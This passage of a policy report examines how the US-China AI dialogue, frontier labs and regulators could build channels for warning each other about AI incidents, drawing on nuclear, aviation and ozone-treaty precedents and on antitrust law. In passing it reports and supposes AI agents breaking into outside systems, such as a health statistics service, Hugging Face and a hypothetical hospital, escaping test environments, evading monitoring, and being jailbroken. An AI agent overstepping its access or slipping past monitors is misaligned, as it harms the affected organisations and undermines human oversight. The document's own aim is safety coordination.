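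*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes a post in which Kratsios repeated his objection to global governance. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports the Chinese position, which the foreign ministry gave at a briefing two days after the summit statements. This disagreement would matter only if either government wanted the dialogue to produce rules for anyone else.

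The Chinese statement also promised a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries "as soon as possible". Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that he saw these steps as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two presidents getting on (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). That seems a fair reading of the aim. But the warmth between Trump and Xi also made the agreement possible, and no official has yet run the channel for a year, so it is too early to say that it no longer depends on that warmth.

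### What happened in November

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, whose purpose was partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in charge. They had also agreed to set up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents.

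A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced a date for the exchange or explained who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent spoke of notifying the other side swiftly but gave no deadline.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. It mentions an intention to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but does not mention the AI dialogue or the incident channel. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum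 Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". He also said that he opposed strong regulation of AI.

It is unclear whether officials held a separate exchange that month or whether the governments count the summit as that exchange. Private technical talks may have gone further than the leaders did. But the published terms still consist of only a sentence or two from each government and some remarks by Bessent, and they don't cover triggers, staffing or response times.

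As in September, the two sides met despite a dispute. The United States had tightened its restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China three days before the summit, and Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders left the issue unresolved.

### A standing dialogue

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, has the most detailed plan for supplying what is missing. It proposes a permanent mechanism with four functions that would support each other.

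Officials would first develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents. They would routinely exchange information about risks, incidents and each country's rules, and set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents. After an incident, they would consult and review what had happened, much as the American and Soviet navies did every year.

Suppose an agent from a Chinese company gets into an American hospital's computers while trying to finish an ordinary task. Officials might already have agreed, as part of the shared categories, that an AI system entering critical infrastructure without permission is serious enough to report, whatever its operator intended. The Chinese duty officer would use the notification procedure to see whom to contact and what to include. The American receiving the message would have some idea from earlier exchanges of how such agents behave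 and what a Chinese regulator can order the company to do. At the review, the two sides could compare logs and discuss any delay, such as a first message that took nine hours.

Each government would appoint representatives to oversee a coordinating group, which would run the mechanism. Subgroups would include technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and would cover both military and civilian matters. Governments would use existing defence channels for incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as a drone behaving unpredictably near a ship. These channels include the maritime consultations and the telephone link between the defence ministries. Godek and Elmgren propose introducing these arrangements in phases.

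They model their proposal on the maritime agreement, a slightly odd choice given its record. They argue that Washington and Beijing can keep up a dialogue when it meets regularly, has a narrow scope and is useful to both sides. The maritime meetings partly support this, since they have resumed after every suspension, but they have tended to stop when tension was highest. That is a nuisance when the task is reviewing last year's accidents, but it would defeat the purpose of an alert system. It would therefore make sense to keep the alert line separate from the meetings, and for both governments to say in advance that it stays open when they suspend everything else.

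Keeping the scope narrow may also be difficult. The plan covers civilian and military systems, definitions, regulation, emergencies and industry, and each of these gives someone a reason to object. The phased approach helps because definitions and a tested contact point could come first, with the sensitive subgroups later. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise argues that Washington and Beijing should get into the habit of talking, and they can start with routine subjects.

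### Would anyone send a warning?

Harjani, a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that an alert mechanism was well within both countries' reach, but he doubted they would use it effectively. One reason they might not is that warnings reveal information to a rival. An American alert about an escaped agent would reveal something to Beijing about what the model can do, which systems it reached and how quickly the lab noticed. A country that detects a rival's agent in its networks might also keep quiet to avoid showing how good its monitoring is.

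The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models found would be a hard test for the channel. An early, specific warning would help China protect its banks, but it would also help its intelligence services attack anyone who had not yet fixed the problem. American intelligence agencies might prefer Chinese systems to stay weak. The channel will probably work best for incidents that the other side is likely to discover anyway, because the sender then gains very little by staying silent. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out the sensitive details, though he thinks distrust could hinder them.

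Governments could also abuse the line. Besides passing off a deliberate intrusion as an accident, a state could disguise an accusation as a safety notice, planning to publish it later. It could also flood the other side with trivial reports, or demand technical details on the pretext of clearing up an incident. Suspicion of this kind already surrounds the talks. Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted them because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). A regular review would discourage abuse, since officials would have to defend last year's alerts to people who had investigated them, but it would not stop a government that thought one lie was worth the consequences.

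It is also unclear who would answer a warning. Bessent's Treasury negotiated the American side of the channel, but it doesn't test AI models, defend networks or command military forces. In China, the commerce ministry, the foreign ministry, the internet regulator and the military all have some claim to the subject. Officials might treat an AI agent's break-in at a port as a cybercrime, a trade matter or an act of war, depending on which agency hears of it first. The link with trade adds another risk, because a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks. But the Treasury also has advantages, because Bessent and He meet often, their talks have produced agreements, and both can reach their presidents.

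Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody knows what kinds of notification the two countries would give each other. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria, a technical accident could look like an attack. Better definitions would reduce that danger, but only if the government that should give the warning knows about the accident.

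The absence of companies is serious because a lab, unlike a navy that reports to its government, may keep an incident to itself. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian service for health insurance statistics. Australia is a close American ally, but the Australian technology magazine Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not hear about the breach until September. A hotline between Washington and Canberra would not have helped during those months unless someone at OpenAI had told Washington.

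Between rivals, a late report from a lab could make things worse than having no channel. Suppose Beijing finds an American AI agent in a power company's network and at first puts the chance that the intrusion was deliberate at 20%. It assumes that Washington would send an early warning after 80% of accidents, but also after 10% of deliberate intrusions, as cover. A warning would lower Beijing's estimate to about 3%, but the lack of one, even if only because the lab told Washington too late, would raise it to about 53%.

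But suppose Washington hears from its labs in time to warn anyone after only 20% of accidents. If Beijing knew this, the absence of a warning would raise its estimate of the chance of an attack only from 20% to about 22%. If Beijing doesn't know, the four in five accidents that come without a warning will look like probable attacks. These numbers are invented, but any government that promises to report what its companies do faces this problem. Before Washington tells Beijing that it will warn of serious incidents, it needs to be fairly sure that OpenAI, Anthropic and the other labs will tell it about them in time.

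## How did other industries learn to share their failures?

AI labs, like most companies, don't like reporting their own failures. Nuclear operators, airlines and users of ozone-destroying chemicals didn't like it either, but they all ended up sharing information that could embarrass them or cost them money. Each started only after a disaster or a near-disaster.

### Nuclear operators inspect each other

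In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they realised their mistake in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged his superiors to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached those customers. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

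A presidential commission told the nuclear power industry to police its own standards, on top of stricter federal rules. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked around 2010.

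INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third of them were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, where they also watched staff handle simulated emergencies. Writing and reviewing the report took another week or two. The plant then had to set out how it would fix each problem. INPO used a private website to share lessons that might help others, without naming the plant.

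INPO showed the full results only to the utility's chief executive and the site's managers. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), did not routinely see them, but INPO met NRC officials four times a year and told them if it had found serious problems at a particular plant. A utility could therefore be frank about ordinary mistakes without expecting a fine, but it could not count on INPO to hide serious problems from the NRC.

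Most of the pressure came from other executives. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the heads of all 26 utilities and read out every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5, which INPO had not given since the late 1980s, meant a shutdown. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. One executive told Claims Journal (2010) that when INPO's head calls, "you call him back immediately".

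The grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. The industry's mutual insurer could look at the grades but not copy them, and it charged plants with better grades less. It also required its customers to belong to INPO or arrange equally good oversight elsewhere, which no utility had ever tried to do.

INPO did not have this much influence at first. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged it during its first five years, and a review by senior executives led to INPO gaining more authority. The decisive case was Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where INPO's inspectors reported serious problems from 1984, including staff asleep on the job. INPO kept sending inspectors and letters, and its concerns led the NRC to order the plant to close. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives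 lost their jobs.

The National Commission found that emergency shutdowns had fallen sharply and radiation accident rates were a sixth of their 1980s level. It gave INPO part of the credit, which seems fair, but the NRC had also become stricter and operators had more experience. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants too gently and for taking its money from the companies it inspects.

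### From Chernobyl to Fukushima

In 1983 Soviet engineers starting up a reactor in Lithuania noticed that inserting its control rods could briefly raise the power instead of lowering it. The operators of a similar reactor at Chernobyl did not know this when they pressed the emergency shutdown button in April 1986. Nuclear operators from around the world met in Moscow in May 1989 and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), with regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. WANO included both Soviet and Western operators, even though the Cold War had not yet ended.

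WANO copied INPO's peer reviews but lacked most of what made them effective. Its members had no common insurer and answered to dozens of different regulators, some of them weak. Its reviews were also much less frequent, with each plant due for one about every six years.

Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, was a member. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami at the plant could exceed 15 metres, but the plant's defences were designed for less than six. The company asked for more studies and did not give its regulator the figure until 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant's backup power supplies, and three reactors melted down.

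Peer reviewers were unlikely to catch this because they looked at how well staff ran a plant, not at whether its designers had allowed for a large enough wave. Most were also operators themselves, so they were better at spotting where a plant lagged behind others than at spotting a risk the whole profession underrated. After the accident, WANO's members agreed to extend the reviews to basic design and severe accidents, and to hold them every four years.

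The Japanese authorities had also given people a good reason to keep quiet. In 2000 an inspector who had worked for one of TEPCO's contractors told the government that the company had falsified safety records, and officials passed his name to TEPCO.

### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots. Linda Connell, a former director of the reporting system that followed, told the pilots' association AOPA for its *Safety through confidentiality* that United had also told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which did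 not know what to do with the information.

In April 1975, the FAA began inviting people to send it safety reports, and Connell says that none arrived in the first six months. Pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) explains that they had also helped the FAA with a study of near collisions some years before, and believed it had left out or manipulated their data. The airline pilots' union said that someone other than the FAA had to receive the reports.

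NASA was a good choice because it already studied human error in aviation and had no power to punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it, and NASA runs it as follows:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes what happened on a form with a strip for their name and contact details.
2. NASA's staff check whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If so, they send it to the authorities with the name attached.
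3. Analysts look for urgent hazards, and may ring the reporter to find out more.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy.
5. Staff remove other identifying details, so that an airport becomes "ZZZ", and add the report to a database.
6. If something needs fixing, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it.

The protection is narrower than many people think. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises that the agency will not ask NASA for reports or use them to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. If the FAA hears about a mistake from someone else, it may still record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the pilot had not broken the rules in the previous five years and sent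 NASA a report within ten days.

The original terms were more generous and protected everyone involved in an incident if any one of them reported it. In 1979 the head of the FAA tried to abolish what he called "blanket immunity", because he thought it stopped the agency from enforcing its rules. Pilots and airlines objected fiercely, and he had to compromise. Even a successful reporting system can therefore lose its protections if the regulator changes its mind.

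*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) says the number of reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000 by 1997. It reached more than 94,000 in 2017 and now usually exceeds 10,000 a month. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts over 2.3 million reports in total, from which staff have issued more than 8,150 alerts. Connell says that about 42% of reports don't involve broken rules, so many people evidently report problems even when they don't need protection. In one case, pilots complained that mirrors at a solar power plant in California were blinding them. NASA issued an alert, and the plant's operators eventually changed the angle of the mirrors.

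The number of reports NASA receives can't show whether flying is getting safer, because a rise might mean more danger or just more willingness to report. NASA also does not verify the reports.

The FAA has won some of the trust it lacked in 1975. In the late 1990s it started other voluntary programmes and promised not to punish honest mistakes reported through them. Under some of them, reports go to the agency itself. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives the example of an airline crew who landed on a taxiway in 2017 because flooding had put out the runway lights and they saw only the taxiway's. The crew reported themselves and talked freely to investigators. It probably helped that pilots had reported to NASA for twenty years without coming to harm.

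### An 80% target for fatal crashes

US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents between July 1994 and January 1997, which killed 841 people. A White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, and government and industry set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997 to achieve it. Airlines, manufacturers, unions, the FAA and NASA joined.

Members of CAST had to send senior people who could commit their organisations to act. These representatives could speak freely in confidence, and nobody could pass on sensitive data without the owner's permission. Membership was voluntary, but members were expected to support whatever CAST agreed on.

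CAST began with the deadliest kinds of accident, including controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground without realising it. One team reconstructed ten such crashes, identified what had gone wrong at each step and proposed 106 possible remedies. Another team studied accidents during approach and landing and proposed 192 more. A third team narrowed the two lists to 13 projects that were affordable, practical and quick enough to be worth doing. Each project had a plan for who would do what, by when and at what cost.

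CAST's analysts estimated that its projects had cut the risk of fatal accidents by 73% by the end of the government's 2007 financial year. They reached this figure by weighting past accidents by severity and judging how far each project would have reduced the risk of each one, rather than by counting crashes. An FAA analyst who had taken part wrote in AeroSafety World (2007) that the whole programme would cost $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year.

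The FAA also reports that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits new aircraft and regulations as well as CAST. Their effects are very hard to separate. For example, CAST promoted a device that warns pilots about terrain ahead, but the FAA also made it compulsory. A document hosted by SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, reports that no American aircraft with the device had ever flown into terrain, though a UPS cargo plane did so in 2013. CAST also started after a few unusually bad years, so the accident rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

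The clearest evidence for sharing comes from a smaller problem: so many terrain warnings were false that pilots had started to ignore them. A programme that now pools data from airlines operating 99% of American commercial flights worked out what was causing the false warnings. CAST then developed two remedies, and reports of false warnings fell. A single airline would have found the pattern harder to see.

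Pooled data does not help if nobody acts on it. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that the FAA and the army had not done enough to share and analyse data on collision risk. The FAA had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport, and local air traffic staff had raised concerns. But its officials mostly examined the encounters one at a time, looking for broken rules, according to testimony in Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. Some FAA staff were afraid to report problems, even though the agency had spent decades persuading pilots that they could safely admit mistakes.

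### Finding substitutes for CFCs

CFCs are chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, and to clean electronics. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, under which rich countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. Governments found it difficult to ask for more because they got most of their information about substitutes from the companies that made or used CFCs, and those companies had often said good substitutes were a long way off.

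The treaty required governments to review its limits at least every four years with advice from expert panels. The technical panel had a committee for each main use, such as refrigeration, foam, solvents and fire extinguishers. Engineers from companies that used the chemicals worked with researchers and officials. They served as individuals, although their employers often paid for their time. For each use, they asked what substitutes existed, whether they worked, what they cost and how soon companies could switch. They presented options and left policy decisions to governments.

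Engineers from rival companies on the solvents committee could check each other's claims. Electronics manufacturers used a CFC to clean circuit boards, and many thought they had no alternative, partly because American military standards favoured it. But AT&T found a cleaner made from citrus fruit, and the Canadian company Northern Telecom found that with better soldering it could often skip the cleaning. After that, it was much harder for an engineer to tell the committee that nothing else would work.

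In 1989 the panel reported that countries could eliminate at least 95% of the main CFCs by 2000. The next year governments went beyond their earlier target of cutting use by half and agreed to phase out these CFCs completely by 2000. In 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Governments acted partly because the panel's engineers had told them that deeper cuts were feasible. Evidence of damage to the ozone layer was also getting worse, and DuPont, the largest producer, had decided in 1988 to stop making CFCs and hoped to sell substitutes.

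It worked less well where users did not want to switch. American farmers said they still needed methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, and governments kept granting exemptions. In 2005, the first year of the ban in rich countries, the United States was allowed to use more than a third as much as it had in 1991.

### Which conditions hold for AI?

The successes had several things in common, and frontier AI has some of them.

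| | Nuclear power | US aviation | Ozone | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What forced a start | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl | Crashes in 1974 and 1994–97 | The Antarctic ozone hole | Break-ins by AI agents in 2026, with less effect so far |
| Authority in the background | Regulators could close plants | The FAA could fine airlines and ground pilots | A treaty limited production | Governments can restrict models, but rarely inspect labs |
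| Shared reputation | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Measure of success | Emergency shutdowns, radiation | Fatal accidents per flight | CFCs and ozone in the air | None agreed |

An accident can change an industry without killing anyone. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, but it frightened the public and made executives think they could lose their business. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident was serious but did not obviously threaten the other labs' survival.

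Government authority is important to how INPO and CAST work, although both could easily be mistaken for self-regulation. The National Commission describes what can happen without that authority. In 2004 American financial regulators let the largest investment banks assess much of their own risk under a voluntary programme. They ended it four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated how much they could lose on mortgages. The US government has shown that it can get an AI model withdrawn, but no federal agency regularly inspects frontier labs as the NRC inspects reactors.

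Nuclear operators felt they shared a reputation because the public did not distinguish between them. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's book and the main scholarly account of INPO, takes its title from this idea. Frontier labs are in a similar position if an accident at one lab leads to strict rules for all of them. But many customers can easily switch labs, so one lab's embarrassment may help its rivals.

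The lack of a measure is probably the hardest problem to fix. Scientists can check compliance with the Montreal Protocol by sampling the air, and in 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen. They later traced the increase largely to eastern China. A count of AI incidents, however, depends on what labs notice and disclose, so a lab with 20 known incidents could be more dangerous than a lab with two or just more honest about them.

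Frontier AI models are similar enough that a trick for getting round one model's safeguards often works on another's, so a warning from one lab is likely to be useful to the rest, as the warning from Davis-Besse would have been. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, which makes it hard to keep a report anonymous. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, whereas experts could often guess which lab an unusual failure came from. INPO's private meetings are therefore a better model than NASA's database for reports from companies. NASA's approach might suit reports from individual employees, as long as neither their lab nor the regulator received them.

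### What a lab loses by sharing

The best argument against copying these examples is that frontier labs compete with each other for customers, and nuclear operators did not. An American utility in 1979 usually had a monopoly in its own area, so it lost no customers by telling another utility about a faulty valve. Oil companies compete more, and an American regulator warned the National Commission that the companies might not want inspectors from rival firms to see their technology. Labs have even more to hide, because an honest account of how an agent escaped may also reveal what it can do and how the lab trained it.

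Suppose a lab finds a flaw that rival models probably share. If it says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the flaw will cause a serious accident at another lab. The accident would cost the first lab $200 million through new rules and lost public confidence, so a warning is worth $20 million to it on average. A utility with a monopoly would give the warning because it would lose almost nothing by doing so. But a lab that expected to lose $30 million in business by revealing the flaw would keep quiet. And if the lab expected to gain $100 million in new customers after its rival's accident, the warning would be worth only $10 million to it.

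The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a shared reputation may not be enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* acknowledges that companies will share less if they fear losing ground to competitors. That fear is one reason the agreement among the Forum's members is narrow.

Competitors can still share some information. Airlines compete hard on fares and routes, but a pilot's account of a confusing runway doesn't help a rival sell tickets. Chemical companies raced to make substitutes for CFCs and kept their manufacturing methods secret, but they jointly paid to test the new chemicals for toxicity. Labs could likewise share attacks that get past their safeguards, or ways agents evade monitoring, while keeping their training methods secret. Getting a lab to disclose an unexpected new capability would be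 harder, because that may be both the most dangerous and the most valuable thing it knows.

A regulator could change the lab's calculation by fining labs that hide serious flaws. If the fine were $50 million and the regulator caught half of those labs, silence would cost another $25 million on average. A warning would then be worth $35 million even to the lab that hoped to win its rival's customers, more than the $30 million it would lose by giving it. Insurers could also encourage warnings by charging secretive labs more, as the nuclear industry's insurer did with badly run plants.

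## What does a working channel consist of?

A lab that wants to warn its rivals about a dangerous flaw has to know whom to tell, how much it may say and what the recipients may do with the information. If it has to work this out during an emergency, it may lose days. A working channel settles these questions in advance.

### The parts of a channel

| Part | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Named contacts with authority to speak | The message reaches someone who can't act on it, or nobody |
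| Agreed definitions | One side's emergency looks routine to the other |
| A narrow list of what to share | Lawyers review every message, and serious warnings get lost among trivial ones |
| Limits on use | A recipient turns a safety warning into a commercial advantage |
| Confidentiality | The warning leaks and shows attackers what to try |
| Legal protection | Staff keep quiet for fear of an antitrust suit, or of creating evidence against their employer |
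| A secure means of sending | Spies read the warning, or the sender leaves out the details that recipients need |
| A schedule | Contacts change jobs and nobody notices |
| Rehearsals | People find out during a real emergency that the procedure doesn't work |
| A paid secretariat | Each organisation assumes that another is keeping the contact list up to date |
| A rule for passing urgent matters upwards | A serious warning waits for the next meeting |

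Each contact needs permission, granted beforehand, to confirm basic facts and to get colleagues working on the problem. This authority is easy to forget when naming contacts. After the Hainan collision, the American ambassador had good contacts, but they were no help for the first few hours. Each contact also needs a deputy for nights and holidays.

Confidentiality and limits on use solve different problems. Suppose a lab tells a rival that its unreleased model has become unexpectedly good at finding flaws in software. The rival could keep this secret and still move fifty engineers onto the same kind of work. A limit on use would forbid that, but it is hard to enforce because engineers can't forget what they have read. It helps if only a few people at each company see the messages and those people don't decide what the company builds next.

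Definitions probably take the most work. The Frontier Model Forum, the American developers' joint body, has tried to write some for biology. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes a paper on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Another paper sorts the results of biological tests into those that anyone may see, those for trusted experts only, and those that a lab should keep to itself. A fund that the Forum now manages also supported a test of 322 questions on practical problems in virology, on which two labs could compare scores even if they disagree about what "dangerous" means.

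Busy people are likely to drop the schedule and the rehearsals first. A monthly test message would soon show which contacts had left, and labs don't need hourly tests like those on the Washington–Moscow hotline. The rule for urgent matters also needs to be specific. For example, it might require the secretariat to phone senior executives within an hour if two labs confirm the same flaw.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

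The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response each need their own arrangements, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of knowledge that could prevent future harm, and it runs in several directions. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority, usually required by law, after an event that meets a set definition. Incident response is the urgent work of containing an incident and recovering from it, done mostly by the affected company's own staff.

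Suppose a lab's agent finds a way out of its test environment, but a monitor stops it. The lab might share the agent's method with other labs so that they can check their own environments. If the agent had reached a hospital's computers, the lab might also have had to report the incident to the government. The lab's engineers would have had to shut the agent down immediately, even if nobody had written the report yet. A government can receive such reports for years and still have nobody who could help the hospital.

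Labs will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. If a law gives a lab three days to report a serious incident after learning of it, an engineer who tells other labs about a borderline case creates a dated record of what the lab knew. The lab's lawyers will want to review such messages and will probably advise against sending the doubtful ones. A message suggesting that the recipients' models share the flaw might also start their own three-day deadline, which gives them a reason not to open it. Borderline cases are often the most useful to share, since the public will probably hear about a disaster anyway.

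NASA avoids this problem in aviation by keeping most pilots' reports away from the regulator. The Frontier Model Forum told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file reports, so protecting information sharing is not their only reason to want narrow reporting duties. A law could protect sharing without narrowing those duties, by providing that sharing a warning neither creates a duty to report nor removes one. A lab would then be no worse off for warning its rivals, but it couldn't do so instead of telling the government.

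The Forum also wants reporting deadlines that allow time for analysis, because a lab that must explain the cause of an incident within days may have to guess. Requiring a short notice first and a full explanation later would mostly address this concern.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum runs the best-documented channel between frontier labs. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, partly to create secure ways of sharing information about AI risks, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to decide what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed. It also tried out some briefings. In one, it helped to notify researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several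 jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards.

All six members had signed the agreement by the end of March 2025. It is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- Weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting their training data.
- Threats from people trying to break into models or manipulate them, including who they are and how they work.
- Capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act on its own.

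Recipients may use the information for nine safety or security purposes: detecting threats, preparing for incidents, testing models, strengthening safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, fixing vulnerabilities in their own systems and developing models more safely. The last looks the hardest to police because it allows a lab to create training data that closes a known safety gap, and the engineers who do this may also be responsible for making the model more capable.

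The Forum has built legal and technical systems meant to keep the exchange confidential, protect the companies' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, so the agreement has most of the parts in the table. However, in its public accounts the Forum doesn't mention rehearsals or explain how an urgent warning would be handled at night. Its members may well have arranged both privately. Publishing the contacts' names would be unwise, but the Forum could safely confirm that it tests the channel.

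In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared the information their agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity questions that can serve good or bad purposes. In May the Forum called the first year's results "promising".

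An outsider can check very little of this. The Forum has published its members, the three categories, the nine uses, its income and its board. It has not published the agreement, the number of warnings, how long members took to respond, or any example of a warning that led to a specific fix. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) noted that there were "very few public details" about how the sharing worked. The Forum has since explained the permitted uses, but has still given no figures. NASA counts its reports without identifying any pilots. To show whether the channel is busy, the Forum could likewise publish a yearly total for each category and the share of warnings that led a recipient to change something.

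The best outside evidence concerns distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that were copying their models this way. So rivals use the channel, at least when they all stand to lose money. It would be stronger evidence if a lab had used it to disclose an embarrassing failure of its own.

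The Forum's secretariat is small. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which is tiny compared with its members' spending on AI. All six board members work for member companies, most of them in policy or public affairs. This is normal for an industry body, but it means no board member can vouch for the channel as an outsider.

### Competition law

Competing companies have good reason to be careful about what they say to each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on the subject, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

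Felstead thinks that most safety cooperation, such as sharing incident reports or attacking each other's models to find weaknesses, would probably survive a legal challenge. Sharing release dates or pricing plans along the way would be riskier, because competitors could use them to coordinate. Agreeing to pause development would be riskier still, and he considers four ways of arranging it:

1. Each lab decides for itself to pause, perhaps under public pressure. They have no agreement, so there is little legal risk.
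2. The labs sign a contract to pause whenever one of their models fails a test for dangerous capabilities. A court might treat this as an illegal limit on output, whatever the motive.
3. Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tells all of them to pause if one fails. The labs have a better defence, but one company's failure still restricts the others' output.
4. A law requires the pause. Obeying it does not break antitrust law.

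Safety is a weaker defence in antitrust cases than it sounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers protected the public from unsafe work. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says that case may rule out safety as an excuse for harming competition. Another notes that industries have long used safety to justify standards that kept competitors out.

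For a channel that carries only warnings, uncertainty about the law is probably a bigger obstacle than the law itself. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the law isn't clear enough for a company's lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts directly, and that busy researchers may not bother to ask. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) added to the uncertainty in December 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The article's two authors have an interest in the argument, since their institute drafted a bill similar to the one now before Congress. But Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, has testified that its members were cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

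Private antitrust lawsuits add to the worry because a winning plaintiff can usually collect three times the damages. *The Buist lawsuit* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that a plaintiff named Buist sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026 over an alleged pact to slow AI development. The case is unlikely to make company lawyers more comfortable with calls to rivals, even though it is not about sharing warnings.

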